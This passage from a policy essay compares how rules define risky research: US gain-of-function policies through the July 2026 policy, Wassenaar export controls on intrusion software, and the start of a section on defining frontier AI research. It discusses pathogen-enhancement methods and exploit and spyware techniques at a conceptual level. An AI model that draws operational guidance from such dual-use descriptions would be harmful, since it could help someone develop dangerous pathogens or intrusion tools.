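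Reactions to the new policy were fairly good. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller that it was clearer and more specific in many ways, and gave it an A minus. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports that the policy covered more studies than the old rules but fewer than a draft from the previous year. The extra coverage would require more staff time from universities. COGR, an association of research universities, expected review committees to have substantially more projects to look at.

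The policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that called for its replacement, so nobody found out how well the policy worked.

### The 2025 review at NIH

The order introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" for work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or more transmissible. It repeated the seven effects of 2012 almost word for word but did not list agents. Research met the definition if it would "seek or achieve" one of the effects and could have significant consequences for society. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts told *Science* that this wording was vague and broad enough to stop useful, low-risk studies. Lipsitch was cautiously supportive.

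NIH then had to apply the definition to grants it had already awarded. NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign institutions in countries of concern or without adequate oversight. It would suspend all other such research until a new policy was in place. By July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter in which NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, named another 172 awards for possible suspension.

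Tuberculosis kills more people than any other infectious disease, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics usually cure it, so few specialists expect a laboratory strain to start a dangerous epidemic. Twelve of the suspended tuberculosis projects fell under the clause on drug resistance. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, persist through treatment or evade the immune system. Researchers often find such genes by changing them and seeing which bacteria survive. This can produce a more resistant strain, so the clause, read literally, covers the method. Treatment Action Group answers that the resistance already exists in patients and that the studies aim to overcome it.

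NIH's own specialists had reviewed the same grants. The *Washington Post* reported, in a passage that Treatment Action Group cites, that Memoli overrode them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. Those studies made up roughly a quarter of all the suspended awards. NIH did not deny the change. In a post reproduced by OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, it said it had asked staff for projects that "could potentially fall under the definition", and that staff "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list.

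So the specialists and Memoli, the deputy director, may not have disagreed about the biology. The specialists decided which projects were dangerous gain-of-function research, while Memoli wanted every project for which someone might raise the question. Reviewers using the same list of seven effects will flag more projects if they ask whether a result is possible rather than whether it is likely. A group of scientific societies led by the American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspended research was already under a high level of review.

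No one seems to have published a study measuring how often several review committees agree when given the same proposals, although Diver's method of sampling hypothetical cases would work for this. The dispute at NIH and the advisory board's split vote on Fouchier's paper are about the closest substitutes, but they are weak evidence on ordinary cases because both concern projects that were already controversial.

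### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20, more than ten months after the deadline in the executive order. It replaced the 2024 policy and the oversight rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, argues that a "single, clear standard" now replaces several "complex and subjective policies". One policy is simpler than several, but its definition relies on judgement at every step.

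The definition begins with a biological agent, which is any microorganism, or component of one, that can harm a human, an animal, a plant or another living organism. This excludes so little that even a virus that infects only bacteria seems to qualify, since bacteria are living organisms. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Widening the range of bacteria that one of these viruses infects would count as altering its host range, which is still one of the seven listed effects.

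The category excludes this harmless work because it covers only research that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as a "substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, which mostly restates the phrase. Its examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm product, are more helpful. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh these consequences against a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, so they have to estimate the benefits of research to decide whether it falls in the category.

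The policy now sets two thresholds for the likelihood of a bad result. Research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the effects is dangerous gain-of-function research, and federal agencies may not fund it. Research that "could potentially result in" one is only potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies may fund it after a new national review board confirms that it stays below the higher threshold. The policy does not define "substantial risk", but it defines "has the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", a phrase from 2024. The board must therefore decide how far above non-trivial the likelihood has to be before funding is banned.

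Under the 2012 and 2014 rules, a project in the category continued with precautions. Now it loses its funding, so a mistaken classification has far more serious consequences than it did when the definition was narrower. Researchers must state in writing whether a project meets either definition, and failing to recognise and report dangerous research, even when it was unanticipated, can cost up to five years of federal life-science funding. No comparable penalty applies to reporting too much. Researchers are therefore likely to refer doubtful projects or avoid them. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, reports that Allen Segal of ASM worries they will avoid them.

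Under the policy, purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes how the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology rather than prohibit the computational work. Reviewers can easily tell a computer file from a virus in a flask, but the design work may increasingly be the difficult part of making a new pathogen.

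As of late 2026, the definition is in force, but much of what is needed to apply it is missing. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had issued its guidance and the review board existed. The translated *Science* article put the number still paused at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others study only the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses and don't use a pathogen. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows departments 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of regulatory changes, still listed no NIH guidance and advised institutions to keep watching for it.

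### Four cases under three definitions

A horsepox experiment is also useful for comparing these definitions. In 2017 news emerged that David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, had rebuilt the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company that wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work, which cost about $100,000. Horsepox is probably extinct in nature and isn't known to be a serious danger to people. But it is closely related to smallpox, and critics objected that the published method would help someone rebuild the smallpox virus too.

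The entries below follow from the wording of each policy, except where reviewers have already ruled on a case.

| Case | 2014 policy (listed agents and effects) | 2017 framework (likely pandemic pathogens) | 2026 policy (any agent, serious consequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 in ferrets | Covered | Covered | Covered, no federal funding |
| Horsepox synthesis | Not covered, unlisted virus | Not covered, unlikely to cause a pandemic | Effect matches, but private money and a Canadian laboratory put it out of reach |
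| Boston University chimera | Not covered, unlisted virus | Disputed, depends on the comparison and on who paid | Probably needs at least a review if federally funded |
| Tuberculosis resistance genes | Not covered, unlisted bacterium | Not covered, spreads slowly and is treatable | Effect matches, depends on how serious the consequences could be |

All three definitions cover the ferret experiments, but this is only weak evidence that they work, since everyone involved had those experiments in mind. The horsepox synthesis is the clearest case of under-inclusion. It was dangerous because its method can be applied to another virus, and the 2007 DURC definition describes this quite well, as knowledge that others could directly misapply. But the list of agents excluded the project before anyone had to apply the definition. The 2026 policy removes that obstacle, but it also covers the tuberculosis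 studies. If those studies are as safe as NIH's specialists thought, this is over-inclusion, which a reviewer can avoid only by relying on the clause about serious consequences.

### The case for lists and the case for judgement

Everyone who checks a list can reach the same answer in advance, with almost no effort. A laboratory manager can compare the contents of a freezer with fifteen names without forecasting anything. The list also limits the power of whoever applies the policy. Under the 2014 rules, a deputy director could not have brought tuberculosis into the category by reading the word "potentially" more broadly, because tuberculosis was not on the list.

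Critics of the list reply that it describes the dangers its drafters already knew. The fifteen agents stayed the same from 2012 to 2024, through outbreaks of MERS and the Covid pandemic. Cara Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, told the Senate in July 2024 that policy seldom moves as fast as science, so oversight needs flexible instruments (Wolinetz, 2024). Even when new, a list of agents is a rough proxy for dangerous research. Most research on plague or anthrax has nothing to do with making either of them worse, which is why the DURC policies added the effects and then a judgement.

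These lists are revised slowly partly because governments maintain them, and an AI provider could update its own list far more often. But even a list revised every week would miss anything nobody had thought of.

The argument for judgement is that danger depends on the agent, the change made to it and the state of medicine together, and no list can cover every combination. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the recent change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. Experts who judge consequences can catch dangerous work on an unlisted agent, such as the horsepox synthesis, and can clear a tuberculosis study that a literal reading of the rules would stop.

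Experts can do this only if they can foresee what an experiment will produce, and Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that they always can. She told *Science* that researchers can't necessarily predict an experiment's result, and that this is why they do the experiment. The mousepox accident supports her point. But the tests require only a judgment of probability, which weakens the objection. A virologist who can't say whether a particular chimera will spread better may still know that such chimeras sometimes do. The policies use adjectives rather than a numerical threshold to define how likely is too likely.

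Lipsitch's assessment of the 2026 policy probably carries the most weight here, because Lipsitch wanted stricter rules. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports Lipsitch's view that the wording is so open that agencies could allow too much or forbid too much. When a definition depends on judgement, the people who apply it set its actual limits, so those limits can shift when the people change. Lipsitch had rated the 2024 policy, which combined longer lists with a defined threshold, considerably higher.

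Supporters of judgement can point to safeguards, though none has had time to work. The new board is separate from the agencies that fund the research, which removes one motive for leniency. It must report each year on its recommendations, and published decisions could gradually give "substantial risk" a settled meaning. It may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work falls outside the category. Such audits help estimate how many cases the screening misses, which is the hardest figure to obtain for any classifier. No earlier US policy on this research provided for audits on such a scale.

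On this record, combining a list with judgement worked better than using either alone, provided that the list was long and someone kept it up to date. Checking the list settles the great majority of cases with little effort, so experts can spend their time on the rest. An extra clause could let reviewers cover an unlisted agent when the expected result is serious enough, much as the 2024 policy did for pandemic pathogens. The evidence for this is thin, since the closest policy to it was replaced just as it was about to start.

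The judgement would be harder for AI research, where a provider would have to make a comparable forecast within seconds. A biology committee has months to consider a written proposal that names an agent, a method and an aim. Even so, experienced reviewers at NIH and their deputy director disagreed about the same grants.

### Research that the rules do not reach

Every policy in this history is enforced through conditions on federal funding. This was a practical choice, because the executive branch can set those conditions without asking Congress for a law. It also means that the rules' coverage depends on the source of funding rather than on how dangerous an experiment is.

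The horsepox synthesis fell outside the policy because of its funding alone, whatever the list had contained. At Boston University, who had paid for the experiment became as important as what the scientists had made. The 2026 policy narrows the gap a little. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must screen all its life-science research and report dangerous work with other funding once a year, but the policy only encourages it to stop such work. The policy also only encourages institutions with no federal money to comply, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. The government concedes in a footnote that it needs further legislation to reach everyone. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a working group will look into privately funded research.

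The same gap appears one step earlier, when researchers buy DNA. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA, like the one that supplied the pieces of horsepox, can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a new US policy requires researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the system as workable and recommends that Congress extend it to all buyers.

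A rule with this kind of gap can also encourage scientists to move research outside its scope. If a project is likely to lose its grant, a scientist with a wealthy backer has a reason to move it to private funding or another country, where the government will know less about it. Nobody collects figures on privately funded pathogen research, so it is unclear how often this happens.

An AI provider's restriction applies to everyone who uses the model, regardless of who pays for their research, so it would have covered a company like Tonix as well as a university. But it applies only to the provider's own service. A customer who is refused can turn to a competitor with a looser category, or download a model with published weights and ask it the same question.

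## Defining by technical property: export controls on intrusion software

The biology policies mostly depend on forecasts of what an experiment will produce. A rule can instead describe how a product works, which anyone who has the product can in principle check. Governments tried this in 2013 to limit the sale of spyware to repressive states. Spyware shares many techniques with the tools that security professionals use to find and fix weaknesses in computers, so the description had to distinguish the two.

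The governments acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that has kept shared lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. Members agree to control exports of everything on the lists, so a company needs a licence to sell a listed item abroad. In 2013 the group had 41 members, including the US, Russia, Japan and almost all of the European Union. It revises the lists every December by consensus, but a change has no legal force in a member country until that country writes it into national law.

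The spyware trade had come to light after the Arab uprisings of 2011, when the archives of fallen governments opened. North American and European companies had supplied security agencies in countries such as Libya and Bahrain, according to *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), a Carnegie Endowment researcher's testimony to a US commission. Human rights groups pressed for controls. France and Britain, which had drawn particular criticism for allowing such exports, each proposed an addition to the lists, and the members adopted both in December 2013. One covers systems that monitor internet traffic. The other covers intrusion software and caused most of the later controversy.

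### The definition, part by part

Intrusion software is the export-control term for software that defeats a device's protections to take data or run instructions supplied from outside. The full definition, printed in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), sets conditions on the software's design and function and lists some exclusions.

To meet the design condition, the software must be "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The countermeasures are techniques for making sure code runs safely. For example, address space layout randomisation moves parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory so an attacker can't find them, and sandboxing confines a program so it can't reach the rest of the device.

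Software meets the function condition if it extracts or changes data on the device, or if it modifies "the standard execution path" of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The execution path is the sequence in which a program's instructions run. For example, a document that makes a word processor run hidden code modifies this path.

The exclusions are for hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), debuggers (which let programmers pause a program and inspect it), tools for working out how existing software works, and copy protection. Software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device is also excluded. The whole definition can be written as a formula:

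Intrusion software = (avoids monitoring or defeats protections) and (takes or changes data, or diverts a program) and not excluded

Spyware on a dissident's phone fits the definition because it hides from antivirus software and copies messages. A backup program also copies messages, but it does not fit because it is not designed to hide or to defeat a protection. Apart from the exclusion for tracking software, the definition does not depend on who uses the software, for what purpose, or with whose permission.

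### What needed a licence

The members required licences for systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but they did not put intrusion software itself on the list. They also required licences for the "technology" (in export law, technical information and assistance) to develop intrusion software.

In slides about its lists, the Wassenaar Arrangement gave two reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself. Each instance is different, and any infected device could be an export violation, presumably as soon as its owner carried it across a border. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, which reports conversations with people who drafted the controls, adds that controlling malware (hostile software) would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies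 to share samples.

Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* applies the text to the catalogues of FinFisher and Hacking Team, two European companies that sold spyware to governments, and to some better-known tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Product | What it does | Licence needed under the 2013 text, according to Anderson |
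|---|---|---|
| FinSpy | Runs hidden on the target's device and collects data | No, because it is intrusion software itself |
| FinSpy Master, RCS Server | Communicate with infected devices and store what they send | Yes |
| FinFly ISP | Sits inside an internet provider and inserts spyware into files as people download them | Yes |
| Metasploit | Breaks into systems, mainly for security tests | No, because anyone can get it |
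| DarkComet | Spies on other people's computers | No, because it is openly sold |

Many readers mistook the definition for the list of things they could no longer export. Anderson blames this partly on the layout, which separates the definition from the controlled items. The definition also resembles a description of ordinary security work, and few researchers have a lawyer who can explain export law to them.

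But these readers were partly right. The entry on technology applies to know-how for developing intrusion software itself, so if the definition of intrusion software is too broad, that entry is too. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a phone and writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw matters. Privately explaining the exploit to a colleague abroad could count as exporting technology for intrusion software. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had not meant to control exploits that researchers use for legitimate purposes. However, officials and courts would have to apply the text, which contained no exclusion for such research.

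### The US proposal of 2015

The US took about three times as long as usual to write the additions into its own rules. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, published a proposal for comment instead of issuing a final rule as it normally would.

The proposal required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered penetration-testing products, which security firms use to break into a client's network with permission and find its weaknesses. Its description of controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which was much closer to the critics' reading than to Anderson's. By default, the bureau would refuse a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker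 doesn't yet know about. The proposal also withdrew the usual exemption for mass-market software. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that even sharing an exploit with a foreign national could have required a licence.

The online notice shows 264 comments, though the bureau later put the number at "almost 300". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the objections into three groups. Commenters argued that the entries covered more than the drafters intended and described the target inaccurately, that companies would need licences for many transactions that improve security, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Google, Cisco and Symantec were among the companies that objected. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some of the human rights groups that had campaigned for export controls also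 worried about the broad wording.

The bureau tried to reassure critics with a list of questions and answers. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, replied in a formal comment that the rule was still too broad and ambiguous. The department withdrew the proposal, and in March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the US would ask the other members to drop the control on technology.

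### Whether ordinary security tools fit the definition

The most detailed technical objection predated the US proposal. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the definition equates a common technique, changing another program's execution path, with one of its uses. Much legitimate software relies on this technique. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts a program's functions and redirects them to new code. Programmers use it to debug, monitor and repair software, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by modifying the way the operating system ran.

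Hot-patching, which means repairing a server without switching it off, can meet both conditions. The repair program defeats a protective countermeasure, layout randomisation, by searching the computer's memory for the parts that have been moved. It then diverts the running program to the corrected code. An attacker may take the same steps in the same order, so a description of the steps can't distinguish a repair from an attack.

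According to Bratus and colleagues, a longer list of exclusions would not solve this because the exclusions name finished products while the definition describes components. A debugger is exempt, but it contains a part that interrupts other programs, and a programmer who releases that part alone may have released intrusion software. People would also keep creating tools that nobody had thought to exclude. Controlling only the surrounding tools didn't help either, because programmers constantly move functions out of individual programs into shared tools that generate code automatically. Some of the most promising security research also generates exploits automatically to show which flaws are most urgent.

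A year later, Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, criticized the word "standard" in "standard execution path". The drafters wanted a description that did not depend on anyone's intentions. But a program has no standard path apart from what its developers meant it to do, and in general nobody can recover this from the code. "Standard" cannot simply mean "usual", because programs contain many rarely used features that must still work. The definition therefore still depends on intent, though it is the intent of the attacked program's developers rather than the attacker's.

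Anderson reads the definition more narrowly than Bratus and lists BlackICE, one of Bratus's main examples, among the products that are not intrusion software. They disagree largely about "specially designed", which Anderson treats as a high threshold that excludes tools with only an incidental use for intrusion. Privacy International was also fairly confident in the phrase but noted that most countries had not defined it. Informed readers thus reached opposite conclusions about whether the definition covered a well-known firewall, which suggests that the definition's technical vocabulary made it look more precise than it was.

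I think Bratus and colleagues are right about the techniques, but they probably overstate how many tools would have needed a licence.

The Wassenaar lists exempt software that anyone can obtain, which includes much of what researchers use. The objection was stronger against the US proposal, which removed part of this exemption.

Bratus and colleagues proposed basing the definition on exfiltration, the secret sending of data out of a device, instead of intrusion. Their definition covers software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator, a user or an administrator has given informed permission. This comes much closer to what makes spyware harmful, and it exempts hot-patching because a repair sends nothing out. But it leaves out software that plants false evidence on a device or destroys data, and the exception for an administrator's permission would exempt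 an employer who spies on staff. The Wassenaar members kept their definition.

### Evidence of deterred work

The best-documented case of deterred work is HP's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into popular phones in front of the organisers. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought the flaws they demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the phones' makers. In September 2015 the conference organiser announced that HP would skip that November's contest in Tokyo because of how Japan had implemented the controls. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

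Jewel Timpe, who managed HP's threat research, confirmed the reason to Threatpost, saying that the company saw no clear way to get licences in real time, as the contest required. Ruiu put HP's legal costs at about a million dollars, which Timpe would not confirm. Both said that Canada's version of the same controls was much clearer, and HP still planned to attend the next contest in Vancouver. This suggests that Japan's implementation was as much an obstacle as the Wassenaar text.

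*Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) describes the Zero Day Initiative running the contest in Tokyo again, with more than $500,000 in prizes. This was a month before the Wassenaar members added any exclusion for such work. By then the initiative had a new owner, Trend Micro, which may have judged the legal risk differently.

Other evidence is weaker. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, reported that a student could not publish a dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear. Published research is exempt from the controls, so this may have been excessive caution, though an unclear rule is likely to cause that. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold zero-day exploits, announced it would supply only approved agencies in approved countries. Supporters of the controls would be unlikely to consider that a loss, even though the negotiators said they weren't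 targeting exploits.

These cases show that the wording changed some people's behaviour, but not how many. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had joined the US negotiating team, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every member except the US had implemented the controls by December 2017. If the controls had been as damaging as the gravest warnings suggested, several years of enforcement in Europe and Japan should have produced more examples. But quietly abandoned research leaves little trace, and officials may have read the text more narrowly than its critics did.

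### The human-rights case for control

The controls addressed a real harm. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, which revealed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. A US citizen in Maryland sued the Ethiopian government for spying on him remotely, allegedly with software from Gamma, the company that FinFisher came from. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, discovered the spying.

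Anderson argues that products like these are unusually easy to identify and control. Their makers sell them only to governments, and they have no plausible use in protecting computers. They also need constant support. A 2010 contract to install FinFly ISP in Oman included 45 paid days of network analysis, installation and training, followed by a year of updates. A company that keeps updating its spyware can tell who is using it, and a government can cut off those updates by withdrawing the export licence. Most exported goods stay useful to the buyer after a licence is withdrawn.

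On this view, critics confused a narrow control with its broad definition. This is a fair reply to those who believed that all intrusion software needed a licence, but a weaker one to critics of the US proposal, which named penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Even Anderson, who defended the definition, advised licensing officials to look at a product's advertising, customers and end use as well as its technical specification.

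### The exclusions of 2017

The US asked the other members for narrower language in 2016 but didn't persuade them. In December 2017 the members agreed to three changes. The first made the entries for equipment and software refer to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it, which described spyware servers better. The second excluded software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner or administrator.

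The third change, which mattered most to researchers, exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Moussouris wrote that under the old text, paperwork could have added days or weeks to the response to an attack like WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017.

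Both exclusions depend on who receives the information and why. A description of an exploit is exempt when a researcher sends it to the phone's maker for repair, but sending the same description to a spyware company may require a licence. The members did not change the technical definition of intrusion software, but added a test of purpose to one of the controls that used it.

This dealt with the HP case fairly well, since the contest existed to report flaws to the companies that could fix them. It helped less with research that isn't aimed at fixing a particular flaw, such as when two specialists in different countries compare attack methods. Hinck pointed out that legitimate tools might still fall under the broad definition if people used them for anything other than disclosure or incident response.

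### The US licence exception

The US finally implemented the controls with an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It kept the Wassenaar definition but added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export controlled items to most of the world without applying. A company still has to apply for a licence in these cases:

- The destination is under the strictest US embargoes, as Iran and North Korea are.
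- The customer is a government body, or someone acting for one, in a country on a US list of countries of concern.
- The customer is private but located in a smaller group of those countries, which includes China and Russia.
- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system or its data without authorisation from the owner, operator or administrator.

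The rule still lets private customers in China or Russia receive most of the items if they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of US companies. It also exempts exports to private customers for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and makes a few narrower allowances for government bodies in Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus.

Suppose a US firm sells a penetration-testing console. It can sell the console without a licence to a German engineering company that wants to test its own network. It needs a licence to sell the same console to a Chinese ministry, or to the German company if it has reason to know that the company plans to break into a competitor's computers. Verified access to AI models for security work relies on a similar check of the customer and the purpose.

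The US rule thus made the owner's permission, which was central to the alternative Bratus and colleagues had proposed, a condition on the buyer's conduct. The exporter only has to act on what it knows or has reason to know. This is easier than proving what a customer will do, but an exporter that doesn't look closely may learn very little.

The bureau received 12 comments on this rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. Fatigue after six years may explain some of the drop, but the companies with the most to lose still had strong reason to object. The bureau answered the remaining complaints, mostly about specific points, in the Federal Register (2022). Several commenters found "government end user" vague, so the bureau added a detailed list of examples. Others wanted the exclusions to cover information that helps prevent attacks, not just information about a known flaw or incident.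 The bureau replied that much of this sharing was never controlled and promised further guidance. It refused to drop the requirement for people acting on behalf of governments, although a company may therefore have to check a foreign researcher's affiliations before sharing its work.

The final rule also closed a loophole. Products with encryption fell under a separate entry whose licence exception had no test of unauthorised use, so an exporter could have avoided the test by adding encryption to a hacking tool. The bureau extended the test to the relevant encryption products. The loophole is a small example of how precise categories encourage evasion, since adding one feature would have changed a product's legal class without making it less dangerous.

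The bureau expected few licence applications. In 2020, companies made 980 shipments under the existing entries that the rule changed, 120 of them to countries where the exception would not apply. The bureau had no trade figures for the new entries, so it estimated from broader data that they would add 50 applications a year, bringing the total to 170. At about half an hour each and $30 an hour, the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered a better figure. The estimate includes the time spent on application forms but not the work of deciding whether a product or customer is covered, the kind of work that reportedly cost HP a million dollars. It is also a forecast, so it doesn't show how many licences companies later requested or how many the bureau refused.

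### Hacking Team and the limits of licensing

A definition can cover the right product and still fail to prevent the harm. The drafters had Hacking Team's software in mind, among others, and the EU's control list included intrusion software from 2015. On April 3 of that year, the Italian economics ministry gave the company a global licence to sell in 46 countries without seeking further approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the countries.

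Privacy International wrote to the ministry in March 2014 with evidence that authoritarian governments were using the software, according to its article *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. The ministry revoked the company's global licence at the end of March 2016, after the torture and murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, in Cairo had damaged relations with Egypt. It cited "changed political circumstances", according to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* reports that the company could still apply for individual licences.

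The category covered the product, and officials knew what it was but allowed the sales anyway. A better definition or more accurate classification would not have changed the outcome. A different weakness is that companies can choose their regulator. The Carnegie Endowment cites Gamma's activities in Switzerland as a sign that spyware makers will look for favourable jurisdictions.

The definition was also under-inclusive. The exemption for openly available software exempts Metasploit, but also DarkComet and Blackshades, a similar program that cost $40. Anderson acknowledges that attackers linked to governments have used these last two programs against dissidents. The drafters accepted this gap to avoid regulating ordinary software, and export controls could hardly have stopped people from downloading such cheap programs.

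The EU's revised export law, Regulation 2021/821, took effect in September 2021 and put more weight on the harm. It kept the Wassenaar entries and added a broader class of "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An unlisted item in this class needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

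The US and EU tests can give different results. If a democratic country's police want to put spyware on a suspect's phone under a court order, the phone's owner has not authorised it, so the US exception does not apply and the seller must apply for a licence. The EU's test for unlisted items focuses on repression and would not restrict a sale for a lawful investigation. But it requires officials to judge how a foreign government will behave, and national authorities still make the licensing decisions, as Italy's did for Hacking Team.

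### Restricting companies by name

The US took a simpler approach to NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, and restricted it by name. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but applies the group's lists voluntarily, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2016 that Israel had broadened the language on intrusion software. NSO therefore needed Israeli licences for its exports, and it obtained them. In November 2021, weeks after publishing its new rule, the Commerce Department put NSO and a smaller Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List, which names organisations that US suppliers can't sell controlled goods to without a licence. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that the department would presume against granting one.

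The department needed evidence about what two companies had done, and nobody had to decide whether Pegasus modifies a standard execution path. Everyone else could carry on as before. However, the listing restricts what US suppliers sell to NSO, not what NSO sells to its customers. It also came after the harm, since a government can only name a company it already knows about. The US also applied export controls to named products in its June 2026 directive on two Claude models.

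Named companies can also work through other companies. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, but it suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, restrictions on a listed organisation do not automatically apply to subsidiaries that are not themselves on the list.

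Even so, naming companies can reach businesses that a definition of tools would miss. Techdirt's *entity list* reports that in September 2026 US lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to list Appin, an Indian company that a Reuters investigation described as a leading cyberespionage firm. A hack-for-hire company sells break-ins rather than software, so it may never export anything that the Wassenaar lists describe.

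## Six ways to define frontier AI research

The rules on pathogens and spyware rely on lists, technical descriptions, forecasts, purposes and the names of companies. A provider could define frontier AI research in any of these ways, but it would first have to decide what "frontier" and "research" mean.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares several definitions of frontier AI and concludes that there is no agreed one. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, use the term for general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, sets no threshold for computing power, and predicts that the boundary will move as technology improves. Under these definitions, an unchanged model can fall out of the category when someone releases a better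 one.

Even among people who want governments to restrict AI research, most have not defined which research they mean. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could not hold back AI for more than a few months without some limits on research, ideally narrow ones aimed at general capabilities, but it does not specify their exact scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether researchers obey such limits, but does not specify what the limits would cover. The fullest attempt at a definition is Article VIII of the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning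 AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

### Eight test cases

These cases are invented, but the work in them is ordinary. A "frontier lab" is a company that builds frontier models.

- Library bug: a volunteer fixes an error in an open-source library that splits the training of a model across many processors. Universities and frontier labs both use the library.
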